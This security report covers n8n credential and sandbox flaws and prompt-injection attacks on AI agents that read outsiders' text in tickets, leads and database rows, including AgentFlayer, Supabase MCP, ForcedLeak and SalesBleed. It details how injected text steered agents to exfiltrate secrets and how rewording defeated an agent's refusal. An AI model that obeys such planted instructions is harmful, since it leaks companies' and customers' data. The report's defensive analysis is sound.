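An n8n installation accumulates credentials through normal use. A sales team might connect its customer database, then its mail, and later add an agent that also needs credentials for the calendar and a model provider. If other departments use the same installation, the same key encrypts their credentials too. GitGuardian advises companies to run a separate installation for each team or application boundary, so that one stolen key exposes fewer systems.

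GitGuardian also found that n8n used the key for more than encryption. By default, n8n took every other character of it to make the secret that signs login tokens, so a 32-character key gave a 16-character signing secret. If each character is a random choice from 64 symbols, it carries 6 bits, and the strength falls from

32 × 6 = 192 bits to 16 × 6 = 96 bits.

An attacker who has found a leaked login token can test likely keys against it without contacting the server. This matters little for a random key, because nobody can realistically guess a 96-bit secret, but an administrator may choose a company name or another memorable phrase instead. Before version 2.25.6, n8n could also show any visitor an identifier derived from the key, which gave the attacker a second way to confirm a guess.

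GitGuardian used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 31,793 n8n installations, of which 4,398 showed this identifier. On 129 of those, or about 3%, the identifier matched a weak key exposed on GitHub. GitGuardian could not check the other installations this way, so their rate may be higher or lower.

An attacker with the key could also forge login sessions for users who have no n8n password, such as those who sign in through their company's identity provider. n8n replied that it knew about the issues and planned to address them, then closed the reports. When GitGuardian published its study, it had not confirmed that n8n had released all the changes.

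### Flaws in n8n that need no model

Many of n8n's serious flaws involve expressions, short pieces of code that a workflow's author writes to calculate a value from earlier data. n8n evaluates them in a sandbox, and an expression that escapes the sandbox can run commands on the server.

CVE-2025-68613, published in December 2025, is a flaw of this kind. An attacker needed an account that could create or edit workflows. In a company where many employees build workflows, any of them could have used the flaw to take over the server and reach credentials that nobody had shared with them. Rapid7 (2025) lists the fixed versions as 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the flaw in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but the listing does not show how many organisations they attacked or whether they took credentials.

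Researchers soon found ways around the fix. n8n's *Security Advisory* describes further escapes with the same precondition. Pillar Security, which had also studied the triage workflow for Gemini CLI, found some of the escapes that n8n fixed in early 2026. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company Security Joes had found another escape while testing one of n8n's February fixes. Two more escapes followed in September.

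| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | An account that can edit workflows | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| Further escapes, early 2026 | An account that can edit workflows | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-21858 | Access to a workflow that accepts files, but no account | 1.121.0 |
| CVE-2026-27493 | Access to an affected form, but no account | 1.123.22 in the 1.x line |
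| Security Joes' escape, July 2026 | An account that can edit workflows | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |
| CVE-2026-86083 and CVE-2026-86076 | The ability to enter an expression in a workflow | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

The repeated escapes suggest that n8n cannot rely on the expression sandbox as its only boundary. JavaScript offers many ways to reach the same function, and each fix closed only some of them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) reports that one of the September flaws let an expression run code in the editor's preview, so a user could trigger it just by opening a colleague's workflow.

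CVE-2026-21858 was more dangerous in one respect, because the attacker did not need an account. NHIMG's *n8n RCE in workflow automation*, which summarises an analysis by Orca Security, explains that n8n could misidentify the type of an incoming request when handling webhooks and files. The attacker could then make n8n copy a file from its own server in place of an uploaded one. The copied files could include the database and the configuration file, which contain user records and the material for signing sessions. According to NHIMG, an attacker could use these to forge a valid login and take over the installation.

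n8n disclosed CVE-2026-27493 in a bulletin on 25 February 2026. This flaw let an outsider have an expression evaluated through a form, again without an account. On its own, that expression would still run inside the sandbox. An outsider who also knew a working escape could run commands on the server, so the requirement for an account in most of the other cases gave less protection than it seemed to. A vulnerability scanner's entry, *n8n &lt; 1.123.22*, marks CVE-2026-27493 as absent from CISA's catalogue. This does not show that nobody exploited it, since CISA can list only what it has evidence of.

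n8n updates its own cloud service, but companies that run the software themselves have to install each fix. n8n's stopgap is to limit workflow editing to fully trusted people and give the server few privileges, which The Hacker News reports n8n itself describes as incomplete. The versions fixed in September may no longer be enough either. K-Pulse 360's *Bulletin de sécurité n8n AV26-1160 alerte* (2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued another notice about n8n on 14 November.

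GitGuardian counted 48 CVE entries for n8n between January 2026 and the time of its research. This is a lot for one product, but attackers can exploit some of the flaws without an account, while others require unusual settings. A vendor that publishes its flaws will also have a higher count than one that fixes them quietly, as Anthropic did with Guan's finding. The count is therefore a better reason to update n8n quickly than to choose a competitor.

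### From a leaked API token to the stored credentials

Users can control n8n through its API with a token that carries their permissions. GitGuardian searched public code on GitHub and found 4,576 of these tokens, associated with 1,255 host names. It could reach 896 of the installations, and 321 of those (36%) accepted at least one token. Many tokens seemed to belong to owners or administrators, probably because those users set up the integrations.

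An attacker with a user's valid token can, depending on that user's permissions, read workflows and their past data, or create a new workflow that uses credentials already stored in the installation. The token does not reveal those credentials, but the attacker could still use them, for example to export a customer database. None of this requires an unpatched flaw in n8n.

GitGuardian used CVE-2026-25053, a flaw in n8n's Git node, to obtain the passwords themselves. In a test, its researchers used a token to create a workflow in which the node disclosed files from the server. On a default installation, these files could include the encryption key and the credential database. With both, the researchers could decrypt the credentials without further access to n8n. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.10 and 2.5.0.

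After an attack like this, a company has to replace each stolen login at the service that issued it, which may mean dozens of services. Updating n8n or changing its encryption key is not enough, because the attacker already has the decrypted logins and can use them directly.

GitGuardian's advice would interrupt this attack at several stages.

| Stage | Protection | What the protection leaves open |
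|---|---|---|
| A leaked token gives access to the API | Disable the API if nobody needs it, or put it behind a private network | Stolen browser sessions and other exposed entry points |
| The attacker creates a workflow | Allow only trusted users to edit workflows | A trusted user's token can leak too |
| A vulnerable node reaches the server | Install updates and remove high-risk nodes that nobody uses | Unknown flaws in the remaining nodes |
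| Workflow code reads n8n's files | Run the Code node in a separate container | Other nodes, such as the Git node, that do not run there |
| The attacker forges a login with the encryption key | Use a different random secret to sign login tokens | The attacker may be able to read both secrets |
| A stolen credential opens another system | Give each workflow its own credential with few permissions | Whatever that workflow is allowed to do |

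Updating n8n would stop the attack that GitGuardian tested. Narrow credentials also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. They take more work, since somebody has to create and maintain a separate account for each workflow, but a company could start with the credentials that can be used to move money or read customer data.

GitGuardian also recommends running n8n's built-in audit regularly and sending logs to another system. An attacker can delete a malicious workflow after running it, and those external logs may then be the only evidence.

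### CVE-2026-59207: from permission to use a credential to reading it

A company often wants an employee to use a credential without being able to copy it. Suppose a finance manager stores an API key for the company's accounting service in n8n and shares it with an analyst who needs it for a weekly report. The analyst can select the key in a workflow, but n8n does not display it. If the analyst later leaves the company, an administrator can close the analyst's n8n account without replacing the key.

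Hiding an API key on n8n's screen protects it only if n8n also controls where it sends the key. A program normally sends the key with each request, and whoever runs the receiving server can read it. If the analyst can choose any address, they can send the key to their own server and read it there.

n8n therefore has a setting called Allowed HTTP Request Domains. The finance manager can use it to restrict the key to the accounting service's address. The HTTP Request node, which sends requests to any web address, checks this list before it sends anything. An attempt by the analyst to direct the key elsewhere with that node would fail.

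The AI Agents feature did not make the same check. An agent can use outside tools through MCP, and the person who sets up the agent enters the tool server's address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026) explains that a member with permission only to use a shared credential could enter the address of a server they controlled and run the agent. n8n would then decrypt the secret and send it to that server. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59207* traces the flaw to the agent's separate request code, which never called the check that the HTTP Request node used.

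| Action with the accounting key | What the finance manager intended | Before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Request a report from the accounting service | Allowed | Allowed |
| Display the key in n8n | Refused | Refused |
| Send the key elsewhere with the HTTP Request node | Refused | Refused |
| Send the key elsewhere through an agent's MCP tool | Refused | Allowed |

Because of the last row, the analyst's permission to use the key in practice let them read it. The analyst could then keep a copy after losing access to n8n and use it for anything the accounting service allows, including actions that no workflow performs.

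The attack did not require a model to follow a malicious instruction, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Snyk places the leak in the part of the MCP connector that checks a tool, not in the general running of the agent. The agent feature mattered because it gave n8n another way to send credentials out, and n8n's developers had to add every existing restriction to that path.

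The flaw affected only installations where an administrator had enabled the agents module and somebody had shared a domain-restricted credential with an ordinary member. n8n fixed it in versions 2.27.4 and 2.28.1. An administrator who can't update immediately can turn off the module. MITRE (2026), which maintains the CVE catalogue, recorded no known exploitation on 9 July, but that was an early assessment. A company that met both conditions should consider replacing the affected keys, because an attacker could still use a key stolen before the update.

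Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual scoring system for vulnerabilities, GitLab rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 and Rapid7 rates it 6.5, partly because only GitLab assumes that the damage extends beyond n8n. GitLab's assumption seems to fit a credential store better, since a stolen accounting key is dangerous mainly because it gives access to the accounting service.

The advisory did not cover credentials without a domain restriction, because n8n had no rule for the agent to break. But a member who can send such a credential to any address can probably read it, so a company should treat sharing an unrestricted credential as disclosing it. Even a restricted credential could be exposed to the member if a permitted site displays the headers of incoming requests or lets users set up their own receiving pages.

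Another n8n flaw let a user change whose account a workflow used. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-54305* describes missing ownership checks in the Dynamic Credentials feature. Any logged-in user could replace another person's stored access tokens with their own, even if nobody had shared the credential with them. A workflow that was supposed to save files in a colleague's cloud storage might then save them in the attacker's, giving the attacker the data without revealing the colleague's secret. n8n fixed this flaw in versions 1.123.55, 2.25.7 and 2.26.2.

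### Workflow Identity Hijacking

A workflow can also leak information when its software and model both work as designed. On 9 September 2026, Levi of Noma, who also worked on GitLost, described a problem he calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. Someone who lacks access to information asks for it through an entry point that anyone can use, such as a web form or support inbox. The workflow has access, so it finds the information and sends it back.

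IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* describes an attacker who writes to a company's public support address and asks about the finance director's most recent email. The workflow can read the director's mailbox, and it answers. It checks that its own login is valid, but nobody checks whether the sender is entitled to the answer, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or disguise the request.

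Levi distinguishes this from prompt injection, which changes how a model follows instructions. He says the new attack exploits "whose authority the workflow uses when executing a valid request". For example, if the workflow's author told the agent to look up whatever the sender asks for, the stranger's message is a normal request and the agent follows its instructions by answering.

The distinction is less clear when the workflow has a narrower task. Suppose the author told the agent only to answer questions about deliveries, but also gave it access to the director's mailbox. A message that gets the agent to summarise the mailbox has changed the agent's task, which is prompt injection even if the message is short and polite. GitLost, in which Levi had to reword an ordinary-looking request before the agent complied, was a similar borderline case. The author's instructions matter more to the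 distinction than the tone of the stranger's message.

In both versions, the damage depends on the workflow having access that the stranger lacks. *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) quotes Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, who identifies this as the confused deputy problem, known since 1988. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. The word "backdoor" in the headline is misleading because the attacker enters through a form or inbox that the company opened on purpose.

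IT Brew names one platform on which Noma found the risk, "Google Workflows", and reports Noma's statement that Google acknowledged the finding and confirmed a fix. It does not describe an attack on a real company. The name could refer to more than one Google product, and it is unclear whether Noma tested Workspace Studio, which lets users automate tasks in mail and documents. In August, Google (2026) had announced controls for Workspace Studio, including a test version of identity attribution and an option to require a user's approval for sensitive steps. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) warns that attackers may target workflows that act with a user's authority. These controls may be unrelated to the fix Noma described.

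The same problem can arise in n8n, although Noma is not known to have tested it. An n8n node uses the credential that the workflow's builder selected, whoever started the run. If a public form starts the workflow, a stranger's request runs with that credential. Encrypting the credential and restricting its domains would not help, because the stranger would receive the data it protects even if n8n never disclosed the credential and sent it only to the right service.

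### Checking what the requester may see

Levi's simplest recommendation is to have the workflow's first step check the sender's email domain and drop requests from outside the company. This would stop the stranger in his example if the company's mail system also detects forged sender addresses. However, many workflows can't use this rule because they have to answer outsiders, as a support inbox does. The check would also let any employee ask for the finance director's mail, because all employees write from the company's domain.

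A more precise check compares the requester's permissions with the information requested. Suppose a supplier asks an n8n workflow whether the company has paid an invoice, and the workflow's credential can read every supplier's invoices. If the agent searches for whatever invoice number the message contains, one supplier can learn about another's business. The workflow's author could prevent this by requiring suppliers to log in and using an ordinary database step to retrieve only the logged-in account's invoices. The agent could still write the reply, but it would never receive another supplier's invoice.

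That database step has to take the supplier's identity from the login, not from the message or the model's interpretation of it. Otherwise a supplier could claim to be somebody else. Levi similarly recommends an explicit authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action, and warns companies against using the model's own guardrails as that check.

The security executives whom Alger quotes mostly agree. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust points out that a finance chief and an anonymous attacker could send the same sentence, and a model given only that sentence can't tell them apart. He recommends short-lived access tied to the actual requester. He also recommends separating the ability to read sensitive data from the ability to reply to outsiders, which would remove one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. Several of these executives work for companies that sell access controls,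 so they have a commercial reason to call this an access problem, but Haber's example supports the point without relying on any product.

Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio goes further, arguing that filters on the model cannot detect such attacks because the request's wording is harmless. This is too strong for the director's mailbox example, since a model told that a message came from a public inbox might well refuse to summarise an executive's email. The invoice request would be much harder to detect, because a genuine supplier would ask the same question in the same words, and only the company's records show who may have the answer.

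Jeremy London of Keeper Security advises companies to log who made each request, which identity the workflow used, what data it opened and why the access was permitted. If a log held only the prompt and the model's answer, an investigator would see an ordinary question about an invoice and a correct reply. To recognise a leak, the investigator would also need to know which supplier had asked.

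## Data synchronisation: outsiders' text in tickets, sales leads and database rows

Data synchronisation can erase the record of who wrote a message. When an integration copies a message from one business system to another, it may create the copy under its own account, so the second system shows a company account as the author of an outsider's text. If the message was a supplier's request, a workflow that relies on that author record cannot check what the supplier is allowed to see.

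In 2025 the security companies Zenity, General Analysis and Noma each demonstrated how text written by outsiders could make a company's agent act against the company's interests. None of the demonstrations involved theft from a real company. Vendors have since changed some of the products, but researchers found closely related flaws in 2026.

### One support ticket and its copies

Suppose a customer emails a software company's support address to report that exported invoices show the wrong date. Zendesk, a help-desk product, turns the email into a ticket, and an integration copies the ticket to Jira, where the company's developers track their work. Companies often connect the two products this way (Willison, 2025, *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*). A developer then asks a coding agent to look into the Jira ticket.

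| Step | Who wrote the text | Whom the system names as author | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email becomes a Zendesk ticket | The customer | The customer | Nothing, since no agent is involved |
| The integration copies the ticket to Jira | The customer | The integration's account | Nothing yet |
| The agent reads the Jira ticket | The customer | The integration's account | Read code, run commands and comment on the ticket, with the developer's access |
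| The integration copies the agent's comment to Zendesk | The agent, perhaps under the customer's influence | The integration's account | Nothing more, but the customer may be able to read the comment |

The table assumes that the integration has its own account in each system. In practice, the name on a copied record depends on how somebody set up the connection. Redpanda, for example, sells software for connecting agents to business systems. According to its documentation, an administrator who connects Zendesk with an API token also enters a Zendesk user's email address, and the connector's calls then use that user's identity and role.

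Suppose the company has a guard that lets the agent read only tickets created by company accounts. The guard would block a ticket that a customer filed directly in Jira, but it would let the copied ticket through because the integration's account belongs to the company. Jira's author field correctly records which account created the ticket, but the guard wrongly treats that account as the source of the text. Author checks on GitHub have a similar gap when a trusted account passes on a stranger's text.

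The company could mark the integration's account as untrusted. The guard would then hide every support ticket from the agent, including the one about the invoice bug that the developer wants to fix.

The customer's name may still appear in the body of the ticket, for example in a line copied from the email. A guard can't rely on that line, because the customer also writes the body and could add a sentence claiming that an engineer reported the problem. The guard needs a separate field that customers cannot fill in.

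### AgentFlayer: from a support email to a developer's files

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack by this route. Its author, Marina Simakov, published it on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk Labs (2025). The attack targeted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A developer had connected Cursor to Jira through MCP, so the agent could read and answer tickets as well as work on the code.

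An outsider would start by emailing a support address connected to Zendesk. Simakov's tests began one stage later, with a malicious ticket already in Jira, so they show what the agent did with the ticket but not whether a particular Zendesk connection would deliver the text intact. This gap is small because such connections are designed to copy the text.

In the first test, the ticket contained a request for the agent to find API keys in the project's repository. The agent refused, citing good security practice. Simakov then replaced the term "API key" with a harmless word and described what the key looked like. This time the agent found a login token in the repository and disclosed it.

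She got secrets out in two ways. The agent could post them as a comment on the Jira ticket or include them in a web request to an address the attacker controlled. The comment is especially useful to an attacker if the integration copies in both directions, because the secret may then appear in the customer's own support ticket.

The second test concerned files outside the repository. Simakov put dummy login details for Amazon's cloud service in her home folder and turned on a Cursor setting called External-File Protection, which did not stop the agent from reading them. The agent rejected several requests before a disguised one succeeded. It then found the login details and prepared to send them to an outside site. But Simakov had switched off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking for approval, so the details never left her computer. The test shows that a ticket can make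 the agent look for personal credentials, and given the first test, it is safe to infer that a ticket can also make the agent steal them.

Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or a file. The developer still has to ask the agent to handle the ticket with auto-run on. Zenity considers auto-run common because people tire of approving every tool call. With auto-run off, the developer might notice an odd web address or comment when asked to approve a tool call, and stop the attack.

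Zenity reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Three days later Cursor replied that it was a known issue, but did not promise a fix. It advised users to connect only MCP servers that access trusted content, and to use `.cursorignore` to list what the agent should not read. The first recommendation is hard to follow because Jira looks like an internal system, and a developer may not know that support emails end up there. Zenity describes the ignore file as a best-effort control, and the file would not help with a secret that nobody knew was in the repository.

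### Supabase: a support message in a shared database

Supabase provides databases for web applications, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a case in which General Analysis used an application that kept its customers' support messages in the same database as its private data.

The database had row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each account may read or change. Such rules can limit each customer to their own tickets. However, the developer's agent connected through an account called `service_role`, which bypasses these rules.

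The attacker submitted a support message as an ordinary customer. When the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent read the message and followed the instructions in it. It copied the contents of a private table of access tokens into the attacker's ticket. The attacker only had to reload the support page to read the tokens.

No integration had copied this message under another name, and the database may have recorded that a customer wrote it. But the agent received the message as part of a query result, and nothing in the system restricted what the agent could do after reading a customer's text. Keeping the author's name is therefore useful only if the system acts on it.

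The attack needed an agent whose account could read the token table and write to the tickets. It also needed a developer who approved the agent's database calls or let them run automatically.

Supabase first replied in July 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers. It complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages. It also announced work on narrower permissions, clearer warnings and a model to detect injection attempts. One commenter compared using such a model to cleaning up a stranger's program and then running it with full trust.

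Supabase published a longer reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), on 16 September. It disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security, but concedes that the server in this case operated with higher privileges. The two descriptions are compatible, because the database enforced its row-level rules, but those rules did not cover the account the agent used. They therefore would not have protected the tokens. Supabase also stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

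Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a running application. The reply admits that many of the people concerned have no test database, because they build an application alone with AI tools and work directly on the live database. For them, Supabase offers settings that limit the agent to one project, certain tools or read-only access. By July 2026, Supabase also ran a hosted version of the server and recommended read-only mode by default, though users still had to switch it on.

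### ForcedLeak: a web form that creates a sales lead

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public web page and turns each entry into a lead, the record of a possible customer. Its Agentforce product lets companies build agents that work with these records. On 28 July 2025, Noma reported an attack that combined Web-to-Lead and Agentforce. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10.

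According to Noma's report, reproduced on a security forum (Nytro, 2025, *ForcedLeak*), Noma put its instructions in the form's description field because that field accepted 42,000 characters. The fields for names, company and email address accepted 40 to 80 characters each, which Noma considered too few.

The text did nothing until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. In Noma's test, the agent then looked up other leads' email addresses and included them in the web address of a picture at the end of its answer. Loading the picture sent a request to that web address, which delivered the email addresses to whoever ran the site.

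Salesforce had a list of sites from which its pages could load images. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The check on outgoing requests worked as written, but nobody had confirmed that Salesforce still owned every domain on the list.

The wording of the employee's request also mattered. Noma settled on one that asked the agent to answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. A salesperson might well write this, but following it means doing what the stranger asks. A request only to summarise the lead might have been less dangerous, and Noma's result does not show how often everyday requests would have triggered the leak.

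Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. It regained control of the expired domain and stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses, SecurityWeek reports. Salesforce began enforcing this restriction, called Trusted URLs, on 8 September 2025, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The fix blocked the route by which data left, but an outsider's text could still reach the agent and steer it.

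### New exits from the same form in 2026

Two later attacks on Agentforce also began with a public lead form. *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (Security Boulevard, April 2026) described one that the company Capsule Security calls PipeLeak. In that attack, the agent sent CRM data out by email. According to Claw Times, a small news site that cites VentureBeat, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required a person to confirm agents' emails by default.

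Zenity published the other attack, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the agent leaked company names and deal sizes through DNS lookups, which bypassed Trusted URLs. Zenity chose those fields for its test, but the agent's query tool could also reach accounts and contacts. Salesforce learned of the flaw in June and finished fixing it on 18 August.

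In less than a year, researchers found three ways to get data out through the agent, using a picture, an email and a name lookup. Salesforce blocked each one after receiving a report. It could not block strangers' text in the same way, because a lead form has to accept that text and salespeople want an agent to read it. Somebody may find a fourth way to get data out, so a company that uses such an agent also has to limit the records the agent can query.

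Capsule found a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. Outsiders' text entered through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents and internal websites. Security Boulevard reports that this text could trigger actions connected to the agent and send customer data to an attacker's email address. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, also records that both vendors issued patches. Claw Times claims that Microsoft's patch did not fully prevent the leak, an important claim that needs better support than a second-hand report.

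Some platforms also let an agent pass work to other agents. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested this on ServiceNow, a platform for handling support requests, by planting an instruction in a ticket. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that an agent with a simple task, such as sorting tickets, called on others that could read customer records and send email. Limiting the sorting agent's permissions would have given little protection, because the other agents had the permissions it lacked. ServiceNow told Costello that the system worked "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. Costello would prefer it to be off until customers choose to turn it on.

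Intruders also steal CRM data through integrations without steering an agent. In June 2026, an intruder used the infrastructure of Klue, a market intelligence company, to reach sales data that Klue's customers held in Salesforce and other systems. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) traces the breach to an attack on OAuth, which lets users give one service access to their data in another. Handling tickets and leads more safely would not protect these connections.

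### Read-only access and row-level permissions

Read-only access would have blocked the last step of the Supabase attack, in which the agent wrote the tokens into the ticket. The agent could still have read them, and if it could also request web pages, as Cursor did in Zenity's test, it might have sent them directly to the attacker. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. Read-only access would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent leaked the data without changing any record in the CRM.

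Row-level permissions reduce how much data an attacker can obtain if they apply to the agent's account. How much they help depends on which rows the owner lets that account read.

| What the agent can read while it handles a support ticket | What a malicious ticket could expose |
|---|---|
| The whole database | Access tokens and every customer's data |
| The support tables | Other customers' messages |
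| The rows of the customer who wrote the ticket | Data that this customer may already see |

Tansive, which makes software for controlling agents, gives an example of the middle arrangement, in which a support engineer's agent can query only the ticket and message tables. This would have protected the tokens in General Analysis's test. The narrowest arrangement also protects other customers, but the agent could no longer compare tickets to see whether several people have the same problem.

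The narrowest arrangement also needs a trustworthy record of who wrote the ticket. In a single database, the system can take the customer's identity from their login. When an integration copies the ticket to a second system under the integration's own name, the second system may no longer have the customer's identity.

Supabase and Salesforce also rely on human approval. Supabase recommends that developers manually approve each tool call, but warns that they will tire of this and that part of a request may not be visible on the screen. Salesforce requires confirmation only for emails, which is less of a burden and lets the employee check the recipient. An employee who expected the agent to email the lead might still approve the message without noticing that it contains other customers' data.

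### Labels that survive copying

An integration could record who wrote the original text and how it arrived, such as "customer, by email", in a field on each Jira ticket that only the integration can write to. The harness would read this field before giving the ticket to the agent, and switch off the tools for commenting and requesting web pages. The developer could still ask for an explanation of the invoice bug, but the customer could not use the agent to send anything out.

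Every system on the route has to preserve the label, which is difficult when people or models rewrite the text. A support employee may paste a customer's message into a new ticket, which then carries the employee's name. A model may combine ten tickets from different authors into one summary. The safe rule is to give any combined text the label of its least trusted source, much as TaintAWI treats a model's answer as tainted if its prompt was tainted. Over time, this rule could mark most of a company's records as untrusted, and employees would be tempted to override it.

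Software outside the model has to enforce the label. Supabase instead tried adding warnings to query results that told the model not to follow commands in them. It tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to deceive, and also experimented with models that classify dangerous content. Supabase reports that both measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and it gives no success rates.

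### Copying fewer fields, and copying without a model

In a fixed field mapping, the integration's author decides in advance which fields to copy and where each one goes. This helps mainly by leaving out fields where an attacker could write instructions. A mapping that copies the whole description still delivers those instructions intact, but one that copies only the product, the version and a category the customer picked from a menu leaves an attacker almost no room to write anything. The developer then has to follow a link to Zendesk to read the description, which takes time on every ticket.

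Limiting the length of a field is a weaker compromise. Noma rejected the lead form's short fields as entry points for the instructions it wanted to use, but did not report testing them. The four short fields together hold 240 characters, and an agent that reads the whole record receives all of them.

A mapping can also restrict what is sent back. If Jira comments return to the customer only after a support employee releases them, the agent cannot use its comment to deliver a secret. The web request in Zenity's test would still have worked, so the company would have to restrict web requests as well.

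Companies can also use an ordinary program instead of a model to copy the records. An integration usually has write access to both systems, so a model copying records could follow a customer's instruction and change the wrong record. Using an ordinary program protects the integration's credentials but not the agent that later reads the copy. The AgentFlayer attack, for example, did not depend on a model in the connection between Zendesk and Jira.

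When the copying step needs a model's judgement, for instance to decide which team should receive a ticket, the model can choose from a fixed list without having any tools, and an ordinary step can do the copying. For agents with more varied tasks, Supabase recommends the CaMeL design, which divides the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model controls the actions and the flow of data. Supabase gives no figures on how well this works.

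The GitInject experiments tested a related defence, the trusted-author filter. The attackers in those experiments used their own GitHub accounts, so the filter could recognise them. Its success is little evidence that it would work on a ticket that arrives under the integration's name.

Permissions are easier to verify than a model's resistance to malicious instructions, because the database should refuse a forbidden query however the request is worded. An administrator can test them by logging in with the agent's account and trying to read the token table. To test the labels, the administrator can send a harmless email to the support address and follow it into Jira, checking at each step which author the system records and whether the guard lets the agent read the text.
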